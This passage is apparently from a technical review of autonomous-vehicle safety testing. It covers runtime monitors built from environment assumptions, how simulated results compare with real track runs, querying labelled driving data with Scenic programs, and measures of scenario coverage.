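where Φ is the safety specification. The system must be able to check A efficiently while it operates. Ideally, A is also the weakest sufficient assumption, which means that it excludes no environment in which the system would have been safe.

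Take the junction with the stalled car again. With a reaction time of half a second, braking at 5 m/s² and a margin of 5 m, an ego travelling at v metres per second needs to see the stalled car at a distance of more than

v/2 + v²/10 + 5 metres,

which is 20 m at 10 m/s. The weakest assumption would be that no stalled car is hidden within this distance. But the ego can't check what is behind a parked van. It can check how much of the road ahead is in clear view, so the engineers might choose "the clear view is always longer than the formula requires". This assumption is stronger than necessary, and the ego will slow down for many vans that hide nothing. If the view is about to shrink to 18 m, the ego has to slow to just under 9.2 m/s beforehand.

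The assumption isn't limited to vans, so the monitor works equally well if a bend, a hedge or a broken-down wagon blocks the view, or if the stationary obstacle behind it is a mattress. Engineers don't have to list these things or estimate their probabilities, so the method solves part of the open-world problem.

Finding A is much harder for a complicated system. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues reported success only in simple cases. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) automates the search with a program that simulates random inputs, labels each run as good or bad, and proposes a temporal-logic formula that separates the two. The program then looks for counterexamples and revises the formula. The search may fail, or the formula may fit only the good runs simulated so far. At the junction, the formula might be "the view is longer than 30 m". That is safe,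 but if 5% of junctions have a view of 30 m or less and only 0.1% have a view of 20 m or less, the monitor raises 50 times as many alarms as necessary.

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. Its method lets the user choose which to prioritize, and it can learn formulas that combine several variables arithmetically, as the junction formula would if it also included braking strength. On an industrial model, the method produced assumptions close to those engineers had written by hand.

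Neural networks need a further step because nobody can model exactly how a camera and a network will respond to every scene. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates perception from the rest of the system. It first checks that the rest of the system would be safe with perfect perception, then calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. Proving that the network always meets this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation. Engineers can also use the assumption to train and test the network.

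In all these monitors, A guarantees safety only if the model used to derive it is right. The junction formula assumes that the ego can brake at 5 m/s². On an icy road where it manages only 2 m/s², it needs 30 m to stop from 10 m/s. With a clear view of 25 m, the monitor would report no problem, and the ego would hit the stalled car. Engineers could add road grip to the assumption, but only if they thought of it and the ego could measure it.

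A monitor also depends on sensors. If the camera mistakes a white lorry for open sky, the ego vehicle measures a long clear view. A separate sensor would help only if it didn't make the same mistake.

Some assumptions concern what others will do next, and the ego can't check these in advance. An oncoming driver may seem to be waiting right up to the moment she turns. Likewise, the mattress may fall off a lorry 10 m ahead onto road that was clear a moment earlier. The monitor can detect the violation, but too late for the ego to stop. To prevent this, the engineers would need a stricter assumption that makes the ego stay farther from every loaded lorry.

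The derivation of A also doesn't show how often A will fail on real roads. An ego vehicle that slows to a crawl at one junction in twenty may be safe but of little use as a taxi. Engineers need a distribution over junctions, parked vans and weather to estimate that rate before deployment, and a Scenic program can define one.

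## How simulated scenarios are checked against reality

An alarm rate estimated from a Scenic program is useful only if the program and the simulator resemble real junctions closely enough for the purpose of the test. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. They argue that finding failures, comparing two versions of the software, deciding whether a system passes and estimating its risk on the road all require different evidence. Fidelity here means how closely a model and its simulator match the real world in the respects that matter to a particular test.

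Suppose the simulated brakes in the junction example are slightly too strong and slow the ego at 5.5 m/s² instead of 5. From 10 m/s, with half a second's reaction time, the simulated ego stops in 14.1 m and the real one in 15 m. If an engineer tests this software against a version that reacts 0.2 seconds faster, the simulation can still compare them correctly, because the faster version stops 2 m shorter with either set of brakes. But with a clear view of 19.5 m, the simulated ego stops 5.4 m from the stalled car and passes, while the real one stops 4.5 m away and fails. If every view from 16 to 36 m is equally likely, the simulated failure rate is 15.5% and the real one is 20%.

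Lambertenghi and colleagues call the danger in the 19.5 m case false confidence, because the simulator doesn't expose a real failure. Simulated brakes that were too weak would cause false alarms, and engineers would waste time on faults that the real car doesn't have.

### How small errors add up over a run

Let P(A) be the probability of an event A in simulation and Q(A) its probability in reality, with the same ego in both. An event can be any property of a trace, such as the ego coming within 5 m of another car. The total variation distance between the two distributions of traces is the largest difference for any event:

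d = max over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If d is 1% and the ego fails in 3% of simulated runs, it fails in 2 to 4% of real runs. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, state this bound for temporal-logic formulas with a time limit. They also note that if a coin toss decides which of two models produces a trace, an observer who sees only the trace can guess the model correctly with probability at most 1/2 + d/2.

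The bound is less helpful for rare failures. If the simulated failure rate is 0.1% and d is 1%, the real rate could be anything from zero to 1.1%. The bound is informative only if d is much smaller than the failure rate.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose that, from any given state, the simulator's distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most e. Imagine running the simulation and reality side by side, with their random choices paired so that they agree as often as possible. They stay together at each step with probability at least 1 − e, and for all T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. This gives

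d ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ.

With e = 0.001 and T = 200 (20 seconds at ten steps per second), the bound is 18%. To keep the bound below 0.1% over the same run, e would have to be below about 0.000005. If the starting scenes also differ by 5%, the bound rises from 18% to 22%.

Bian and Abate prove the result for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They also show that no smaller bound holds for every pair of models, because some pairs reach the bound exactly. For a given pair and event, the difference may be much smaller than the bound. For example, an error in how a car's indicators blink may have no effect on collisions.

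Engineers can rarely measure d, because they have only sample runs from the real world. If 3% of simulated runs and 5% of real runs end in a violation, and both figures are accurate, d is at least two percentage points. This comparison gives no upper limit on d, because the probability of some other event could differ far more. Even a record of only whether the ego is more than 5 m from another car at each of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible values, far too many to estimate the probability of each.

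The distance can also be far too strict. If simulated pedestrians walk at exactly 1 m/s and real ones at slightly different speeds, the event "walks at exactly 1 m/s" has probability 1 in simulation and 0 in reality, so the distance is 1, its maximum, even if the difference in speed is harmless. Bian and Abate avoid this by comparing only chosen labels, such as whether the physical distance exceeds 5 m.

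When both models are finite and fully known, a program can calculate a suitable e. However, the known method's running time grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so ten times as many states could take ten million times as long, and nobody has a table of transition probabilities for a real road. Practical studies therefore compare verdicts and trajectories.

### The GoMentum track study

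*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* compared simulated and real runs at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The researchers built a digital copy of part of the site from laser scans and photographs and loaded it into the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu, controlled both the simulated ego vehicle and a real Lincoln MKZ on the track.

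In their Scenic program, the ego turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates and then walks on. The program fixes the starting positions and draws three parameters uniformly: the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The safety specification is

always (distance > 2.5 m),

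measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre and the sides are 0.95 m from it, so a distance of just under 2.5 m is a near miss in front of the car but leaves more room beside it.

VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% violated the specification. The researchers then picked seven cases for the track: two violations, three marginal cases that passed but had parameter values close to those of failing runs, and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones. They left out a second group of violations, which had long starting delays, because it was harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

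On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The researchers had wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a certain distance, but the platform couldn't do this, so they started a timer when the car began to move and launched the dummy by hand when the time was up. Because the dummy was scripted and did not react to the car, the study provides no evidence on how well simulation predicts encounters in which both sides react.

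Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. The seven cases produced 23 usable runs:

| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe (5 cases) | 1 run | 14 runs |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the 8 runs predicted to be unsafe in simulation, 5 were (62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 91%). Of the 15 predicted to be safe, 14 were (93.3%, with an interval of roughly 68% to 99.8%). These intervals treat the runs as independent, but the eight runs came from only two test cases, so the real uncertainty is larger.

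Even so, the simulation probably had some predictive value. If simulated and track outcomes had been unrelated, a result at least this favourable would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time, again assuming independent runs. This is useful for choosing which tests to run on the track. Simulation found violations in only 2% of cases, but five of the eight track runs based on those cases were unsafe.

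The results are much less useful for estimating a failure rate. If 62.5% of the cases that failed in simulation, and one in 15 of those that passed, were unsafe on the track, the overall rate would be about 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated 2%, and most of the violations would come from cases that had passed. One in 15 is probably too high for the whole scenario, because the researchers deliberately included marginal cases. All five runs of the two clearly safe cases were safe, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 52%, so the track data are too limited to determine the real rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that safety claims based on simulation need formal reasoning about how simulated and real outcomes agree, and gives an example as a first step.

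Among the cases that had passed in simulation, only one run on the track was unsafe, and it came from a marginal case. In the simulation of that case, the ego stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two clearly safe cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 m in one run and stayed more than 5.7 m away in the other two. The simulated run's robustness value therefore did not indicate this risk, but the failing runs with similar parameters did. In five track runs of another marginal case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m.

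The researchers also replayed Apollo's logs to find out why the six runs were unsafe. In four, the planner appeared to alternate between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. That run and one of the planning failures came from the same test case. A test case can therefore be unsafe in simulation and on the track for different reasons, and fixing the simulated fault might not prevent the real one.

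### Comparing whole trajectories

Verdicts give only a yes or no for each run. For more detail, the researchers measured the dummy's actual timing and movement in four track runs and simulated each run five times with these values. They then compared the ego's trajectories using two distance measures.

The Skorokhod distance measures the worst mismatch between two traces after allowing for differences in timing. Let x(t) and y(t) be the ego's positions at time t in the two traces, and let r be a retiming, which can stretch or compress time but not reverse it. The distance is

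D(x, y) = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| ).

If two cars follow the same path at 10 m/s, with one car half a second behind the other, they are always 5 m apart. Shifting one car's timing by half a second makes their positions match, so their Skorokhod distance is at most 0.5. The measure treats one second as equal to one metre, which the user could change by rescaling the units.

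Dynamic time warping also aligns the traces in time, but the study's version averages the distance over the whole trajectory. If two long trajectories differ by 1 m at a single point, the average is close to zero, while the Skorokhod distance is 1. The averages over the repeated simulations were:

| Track run | Skorokhod, real to simulated | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, real to simulated | Time warping, between simulations |
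|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Another safe run | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Run with the collision | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Safe run of the same test case | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

After alignment, the real and simulated cars were typically about a metre apart, but at some point in each run they differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move the starting position slightly. Differences in sensor data and computer speed may also have contributed.

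A small Skorokhod distance would let engineers transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality. Suppose the curves of car-to-pedestrian distance over time in a simulated run and the real one never differed by more than D metres after retiming. Retiming doesn't change a curve's lowest point, so a simulated minimum above 2.5 + D metres would guarantee a real minimum above 2.5 m. With D = 5, the simulated minimum would need to exceed 7.5 m, but the largest minimum among the seven chosen cases was 5.95 m. Four measured runs also can't establish a limit for all future runs. The researchers concluded that their simulator produced qualitatively similar behaviour but was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

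Simulations with identical settings also differed from one another. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the timing of its connection to the simulator. For the safe run in the last row, the distance between two simulations was almost two thirds of the distance between simulation and reality. Simulating each case only once can therefore give a misleading result, especially near the 2.5 m limit. Repeating each simulation before choosing track tests would identify the cases with unstable outcomes. The researchers suggest that these cases are less likely to be reproducible on the track and may reveal that the driving system is too sensitive to small changes.

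### Larger comparisons since 2025

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* used a small model car indoors to avoid the cost of a full-size track. The researchers ran hundreds of matched tests in four set-ups: pure simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, mixed reality with virtual objects added to real sensor data, and entirely real driving. They tested two kinds of driving system, one that turns camera images directly into driving commands and one with separate modules for perception and planning.

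Because each set-up replaces only part of the real test, the researchers could trace differences to their causes. Runs varied less in pure simulation than in reality. The perception gap caused more of the differences in driving than inaccurate vehicle motion did. Mixed reality reproduced real failures best. The test obstacles stood still, so the study doesn't show whether simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from scaled-down vehicles don't automatically apply to full-size ones.

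In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used full-size cars on real roads. They wanted to estimate real-world averages, such as the average smallest distance to another vehicle, from fewer real drives. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so each real event has a simulated copy. They had 138 such pairs at intersections and 75 on curves, plus 781 and 423 simulation-only events, respectively.

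They used control variates, a statistical technique that corrects a small real sample with a larger simulated one. Let F be a real measurement, G its simulated counterpart and G′ a measurement from an event that was only simulated. The estimate is

average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG′ over the k other events,

where β is a weight chosen from the data. Suppose the real distances average 12 m, their simulated copies 11 m, and the other simulated events 10 m. The paired events were probably easier than usual, so with β = 1 the method lowers the real average from 12 to 11 m.

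With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

times the variance without simulation, where ρ is the correlation between F and G. With 100 pairs, 900 other events and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls by 73%. In the driving data, the correlations were above 0.9, and the variance fell by 70 to 83%. For the smallest distance at intersections, Luo and colleagues calculate that 807 real events without simulation would have been needed to match the precision of the 138 pairs.

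Control variates require a different kind of fidelity from a pass/fail test. If a simulator always overstated distances by 3 m, its distances would correlate perfectly with the real ones. Control variates would correct the error, but an engineer who relied on the simulated distances directly would pass cars that should fail.

High correlations were also easier to achieve here than they would be for an invented scenario, because the simulator started from recordings of the same events and the same driving policy was in control. A scene sampled from a Scenic program has no real counterpart unless someone stages it on a track or finds a similar one in recordings. Luo and colleagues also tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between 200 real tests and their simulated counterparts was only 0.07, so simulation barely improved the estimate.

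The method estimates averages, which Luo and colleagues warn may not capture rare but dangerous outcomes. For example, testers could know a car's average distance to other vehicles to the centimetre without knowing how often it collides.

There is still little direct evidence on whether simulated and real tests reach the same safety verdicts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. UN guidelines already recommend comparing virtual and physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that pair simulated and real runs, include the full table of agreements and disagreements, like the one from GoMentum, and report routine and borderline cases separately.

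### Finding a simulated scenario in recorded data

Engineers can look for a simulated scenario in existing recordings instead of staging it on a track. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in a certain kind of simulated scene. If it also misses them in matching real images, the failure is real. If it finds them all, and there are enough matches, the simulated failure may have come from unrealistic images. The number of matches matters because a detector that fails in 20% of such scenes has a 33% chance of succeeding in all of five scenes, but only about a 1% chance of succeeding in all of 20.

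*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for single images that match a Scenic program. The search uses each image's labels, which list every object's type, position and heading, to check whether the program could have produced that arrangement. The image may contain extra objects, so a program with two cars can match an image that also shows a cyclist.

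A test of the search used five programs and 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of labelled recordings from real drives. The search returned every image that three volunteers had unanimously selected, plus others. For the scenario of a pedestrian at an intersection, the volunteers agreed on 42 images and the search returned 58. Eight of the extra 16 were correct matches that the volunteers had missed, and the other eight were wrong because of faulty labels. In one, a pedestrian on a pavement was labelled as being in the intersection.

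*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, from November 2025, extends the idea to scenarios that develop over time. For example, this behaviour, adapted from the paper, makes a car change lanes to avoid a stationary car:

```
behavior Avoid():
    try:
        do FollowLane()
    interrupt when (distance from self to other) < Range(1, 15):
        do LaneChange()
```

The algorithm first translates each behaviour into a hierarchical state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state can contain a smaller state machine. Here, the two basic states are "follow lane" and "change lane". A condition on the distance determines when the car can move from one to the other.

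Next, the algorithm matches each recorded object to an object in the scenario. Two recorded cars can be matched in two ways. If the first car stands still throughout, it can't be the one running `Avoid`, so the algorithm rejects that match and tries the other.

It then goes through the recording step by step and keeps track of every state that the program could be in. The random threshold doesn't appear in the labels, so the algorithm asks whether any value between 1 and 15 m would explain what the car did. In the paper's worked example, the moving car approaches the stationary one like this:

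| Step | Distance | What the program allows | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | Follow lane | Follow lane |
| 1 | 14 m | Either | Follow lane |
| 2 | 10 m | Either | Change lane |
| 3 | 6 m | Either | Change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 m | Either | Follow lane |

Every recorded action is possible, so the recording matches. If the car had changed lanes at 20 m, no state would have remained after step 0, and the algorithm would have rejected the recording.

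According to the paper's main theorem, the algorithm reports a match if and only if some assignment of objects and some stretch of the recording, whose length the user chooses, fit the program. The proof assumes that the translation into state machines is correct. The length matters because a recording can fit a program for a moment and contradict it immediately afterwards.

The theorem covers only part of Scenic. A program may use the four distributions `Uniform`, `Range`, `Normal` and `TruncatedNormal`, simple `require` statements, `do`, `do ... until` and `try` blocks with interrupts. It can't assign values to variables, except when creating objects, because a behaviour's next action must depend only on the current situation. This excludes a driver who picks a random braking threshold once and remembers it. The parked car's `PullOut` behaviour uses `while` and `wait`, which the theorem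 doesn't cover, so it would need rewriting, for example with `do Stationary() until` the ego is close.

To test the algorithm's accuracy, the researchers watched 400 nuScenes videos and chose five for each of four scenarios, such as a car waiting for oncoming traffic before turning left. They compared the algorithm with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. The algorithm received labels and a Scenic program, while the models received the videos and a description in English. The models also had to identify which object played each role.

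| Method | Correct answers out of 20 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic query | 16 | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 41 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 | 9 | 6 seconds |

With only 20 videos, the difference between 16 and 12 could easily be due to chance. Both models are about two years old, and current ones would probably do better. The difference in speed is much clearer, although the query's time doesn't include producing the labels.

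All the query's errors came from wrong labels. nuScenes provides positions but not actions such as "turn left", so the researchers used a neural network to infer the actions. In one video, the network's labels switched from a left turn to a right turn although the car only turned left. The theorem guarantees that the query's answer is correct for the labels, but the labels may differ from what happened on the road.

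Crowded scenes are also difficult to check. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects. Eight recorded objects can be assigned to eight parts in 40,320 ways, and queries of that size exceeded the 10-second limit.

Both papers tested how well the search finds matching recordings, but neither checked whether a failure found in simulation also occurred in those recordings. Recordings could support such a check for perception or for predicting other drivers' movements, but not for the whole ego system in a closed loop.

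### A match says nothing about probability

These queries check only whether a recording lies within the support of the program's distribution, not how probable it is. If a program draws the gap in a cut-in from `Range(5, 30)`, recordings with gaps of 6 m and 20 m both match, even if real drivers almost never leave only 6 m. A program in which 99% of drivers run red lights would match the same recordings as one in which 1% do.

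A normal distribution makes the check even weaker because its support includes every number, so no recorded gap could show that the distribution is wrong. For example, `Normal(20, 1)` is compatible, by the definition of a match, with a recorded gap of 60 m, which is 40 standard deviations from the mean. A truncated normal distribution at least excludes values outside its limits.

To test a program's probabilities, engineers have to count how often different values occur in recordings. Suppose a representative set of recordings contains 200 matching cut-ins. If the gaps follow the uniform distribution `Range(5, 30)`, about 100 should be below 17.5 m, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 150 are, the uniform distribution is almost certainly wrong, even though every recording matches the program. Kim and colleagues leave queries that account for probability to future work.

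Finding no match is also hard to interpret. The scenario may be impossible or rare, or the labels may omit something it requires. In the test with 700 images, neither the volunteers nor the search found a car cutting in from the right. If the images had been a random sample of driving, this would suggest such scenes occur in less than about 0.4% of images. But the researchers had excluded every image with more than four objects, and cut-ins may be more common in dense traffic.

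## How coverage of the possible situations is measured

A collection of recordings or a set of tests can have gaps, such as no cut-ins from the right. Engineers look for these gaps by measuring coverage, which is how much of a stated space of situations the recordings or tests have reached. A figure such as "90% coverage" means little on its own, because engineers use "coverage" for at least four different quantities.

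### Four quantities with one name

For example, cut-ins on a motorway might have gaps from 5 to 30 m and closing speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. An engineer who divides each range into five equal bins gets ten bins and 25 combinations of gap and speed. The ego vehicle's operational design domain includes dry and wet roads, each by day and by night, which makes four conditions.

The engineer can measure coverage as the share of the ten bins, of the 25 combinations, or of the four conditions that the tests reach. With data on real traffic, the engineer can also estimate the share of real cut-ins that fall into the same combination under the same condition as a test.

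Suppose 40% of real cut-ins have a gap of 20 to 25 m and a closing speed below 2 m/s. Whatever the gap and speed, 60% happen on dry roads by day. The "diagonal" test set has five tests, all on a dry road by day. It pairs the shortest gap with the highest closing speed, the next shortest with the next highest, and so on. These five pairings make up 10% of real cut-ins. The "common case" set has four tests, one for each condition, all with the most common gap and speed.

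| Test set | Bins | Combinations | Design domain | Real-world probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 100% | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| Common case | 20% | 4% | 100% | 40% |

Either set can claim 100% coverage if its author picks the right column.

Tests can cover a high share of real-world probability and still miss the dangerous cases. In the earlier example where the ego failed only at gaps below 8 m, such gaps could make up as little as 0.8% of cut-ins. The ego could then pass tests that represent 99% of cut-ins.

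How a tool picks tests affects which coverage measure rises fastest. Random sampling from a Scenic program quickly reaches the situations the program makes likely, while a Halton sequence reaches the rare bins sooner.

### Cover and record in OpenSCENARIO

In OpenSCENARIO's constraint language, an author can write coverage goals into the scenario file. These lines add some to the overtaking scenario, with the slow car as the ego:

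```
extend overtake:
    cover(v_slow, unit: kph, range: [60..100], every: 10, target: 5)
    cover(v_fast, unit: kph, range: [60..100], every: 10)
    cover(both_speeds, items: [v_slow, v_fast])

    var final_gap: length = sample(slow.space_gap(fast), @move_in.end)
    record(final_gap, unit: m)
```

According to ASAM's *Coverage*, `cover` marks a value that counts towards a coverage goal. The value can be a field, such as `v_slow`, or the result of an `expression`, such as `v_fast - v_slow`. Here, `range` and `every` divide each speed's range into four bins of 10 km/h, which ASAM calls buckets. Listing the boundaries instead allows bins of different widths. With `target: 5`, a bin is complete only after five samples. The third `cover` line crosses the two speeds, so the tool counts all 16 combinations of their bins.

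`record` stores a value that doesn't count towards coverage, such as the version of the software under test or a measure of how well it performed. In this example, it stores the gap between the cars after the manoeuvre.

Every item has a sampling event, the moment when the tool collects its value. The default is the end of the scenario. An author can also read a value earlier and store it with the others at the end, as the example does with the gap. This is useful because only items with the same sampling event can be crossed.

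The default event can hide failures. According to Foretellix's *Coverage and Performance Metrics*, the documentation for its own tool, a scenario that fails never produces its end event, so the tool doesn't collect the values tied to it. If the cars collided in every run with the ego above 90 km/h, and each collision made the scenario fail, the coverage report would show the bin from 90 to 100 km/h as untested. Scenario authors can define a different event to keep such samples.

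The crossed item in the example can reach at most 62.5% coverage, because the scenario requires the fast car to be faster than the slow one, which makes six of the 16 combinations impossible. The `ignore` option excludes unwanted values, but its condition may contain only the item's own name and constants, so it can't directly compare the two speeds.

ASAM describes the coverage grade as the number of bins reached divided by the total number of bins, but leaves the calculation outside the specification. Tools can also choose different bins. If an author gives no range for a speed, ASAM describes five bins (the minimum, the maximum and three in between), while Foretellix's tool uses a single bin for all possible values. One run would therefore get a grade of 20% by ASAM's description and 100% in Foretellix's tool.

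### Why testers settle for pairs

If ten parameters are divided into five bins each, five well-chosen tests can cover all 50 bins. Testing every combination of bins once would take 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, runs, which at one minute per run is more than 18 years.

Pairwise coverage is a compromise that requires every value of each parameter to occur with every value of each other parameter in at least one test. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed.

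For ten parameters with five values each, 25 tests are not enough to cover every value pair. Each pair would have to occur exactly once, and each single value in exactly five tests. Any given test would then share each of its ten values with four other tests. These would all be different tests, because a test that shared two values with the first would repeat a pair. That would require 40 other tests, but there are only 24. In practice, fewer than 50 tests are enough, a tiny fraction of the 9,765,625 possible combinations.

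Random sampling comes close to covering all pairs of parameter values without any special tool. If a Scenic program draws ten parameters independently and every bin is equally likely, 100 runs cover about 98% of the value pairs on average. Pairs of rare values take many more runs, since two values that each have a probability of 2% occur together on average once in 2,500 runs.

Testers who rely on pairwise coverage assume that one or two parameter values are enough to trigger any failure, whatever the other values are. Suppose the ego fails only when the gap is short, the closing speed is high and the road is very wet. These three parameters have 125 combinations, and a complete pairwise set of 40 tests covers at most 40 of them, so it would probably miss the failure. Traffic with several vehicles that react to one another may well produce such failures.

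Testers also assume that one test represents its whole bin. If an ego vehicle fails at gaps below 8 m, it will pass a test at 9 m, and the whole bin from 5 to 10 m will count as covered even though the vehicle fails between 5 and 8 m. A pairwise test set also leaves out the falling mattress unless the test author listed it as a parameter.

Impossible combinations are a problem here too, because they lower the score and clutter the list of gaps. *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) deals with them by arranging the features of a drive in a tree. Each branch specifies which features can occur together, for example exactly one road type but any selection of events. A temporal-logic formula determines whether a stretch of recorded driving has a given feature. For instance, "pedestrian crossed"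 is true if at some moment a pedestrian is in the ego's lane and at most 10 m ahead.

Every permitted selection of features is a scenario class. A junction with two optional features, "pedestrian crossed" and "must yield", has four classes, so recordings that contain three of them have 75% coverage. With a large tree, the list of missing classes becomes too long to be useful. Schallau and Naujokat therefore also list the pairs of features that never occur together, which works like a pairwise check on recorded drives.

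### Coverage of a scenario database

Many test scenarios come from recordings, so gaps in the recordings can become gaps in the tests. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose separate measures for whether the collected scenarios cover the operational design domain and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings.

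For the design domain, engineers describe the relevant conditions with a set of tags L and sort the scenarios into a set of categories C, such as cut-ins. If N(l, c) is the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, and the engineers want at least n of each, the coverage is

coverage(n) = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N(l, c)),

where |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories, and the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. The minimum prevents a surplus in one place from making up for a shortage in another. With n = 10, a pairing that occurs 5,000 times counts as 10, and one that occurs 4 times counts as 4.

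De Gelder and colleagues applied the measures to the highD drone recordings of German motorways, from which they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. Their 18 tags described the surrounding vehicles' type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres. Coverage was 100% for n = 10, and their published counts give 96.6% for n = 100. The gaps are mostly in scenarios where the ego vehicle changes lanes. In 2,156 scenarios, the ego vehicle changed lanes with a vehicle behind it in the neighbouring lane, but only 12 of these also included another vehicle changing lanes to the right.

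None of the 18 tags concerned weather, light or road type, so the recordings could have reached 100% coverage without including a wet road. If engineers added a tag for snow and the recordings contained none, coverage for n = 10 would fall to 18/19, or about 95%.

The researchers first measured the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, there was either no other vehicle or none whose behaviour fitted the ten categories. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100% without new data. So would adding "driving on motorway", but that category is so broad that it leaves out what the other vehicles did.

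Another measure is the share of relevant vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. The researchers counted a vehicle as relevant if it entered an imaginary box around the ego, and they varied the size of the box. Coverage was 100% only for vehicles in the ego's lane and no more than 10 m ahead. A box reaching 15 m ahead included vehicles two places ahead of the ego in a traffic jam, which had no main part in any category. Coverage fell sharply for wider boxes because vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any category either.

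A vehicle can also be close to the ego at one time and take part in a scenario at another. The last measure therefore takes the share of each vehicle's time in the box that it spends in a scenario, and averages this over all vehicles. The result hardly changed for vehicles ahead in the same lane and was generally a bit lower for the others.

These scores depend on the software that detects the scenarios. Detecting cut-ins that never happened raises coverage of the recordings, and missing real ones lowers it. Adding rare categories captures more of the recordings but makes it harder to collect enough examples of every tag in every category. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what score would be high enough.

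A later review, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues' *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), compares these measures with others. It cites two criteria from earlier research, that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven meets neither criterion, and neither does the number of different manoeuvre sequences in a growing set of recordings. The number of sequences should eventually level off, but nobody knows at what value. Another method in the review divides the design domain into logical scenarios and checks each parameter separately, so it would rate the gaps and speeds in the diagonal test set as fully covered.

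### Estimating the probability of the unseen

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses the question of levelling off from a different direction. It estimates how often future encounters will belong to a category that the recordings don't contain. If N is the number of recorded encounters and N₁ is the number of categories that occur exactly once, then

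P(next encounter belongs to an unseen category) ≈ N₁ / N.

With 10,000 encounters and 50 categories seen once, the estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

This works because removing one encounter from the recordings tests whether it would have been a surprise, meaning that its category doesn't occur among the other 9,999. Removing each encounter in turn produces exactly 50 surprises in 10,000 trials, so the next real encounter should be a surprise about as often.

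If another 25 categories occur exactly twice, a standard formula gives the 0.5% estimate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 0.3% and 0.7%. At 0.5%, a car with 20 encounters an hour would have one of an unseen kind every ten hours on average.

The result also depends on how engineers define the categories. If they sort the highD scenarios into only the ten categories above, even the rarest occurs 819 times, so N₁ and the estimate are both zero. If they describe every encounter to the nearest centimetre, almost every one is unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. A useful scheme puts two encounters into the same category only if the ego is likely to handle them the same way, which engineers may not know in advance. An encounter that the detection software can't classify needs a category too, because otherwise it drops out of the calculation.

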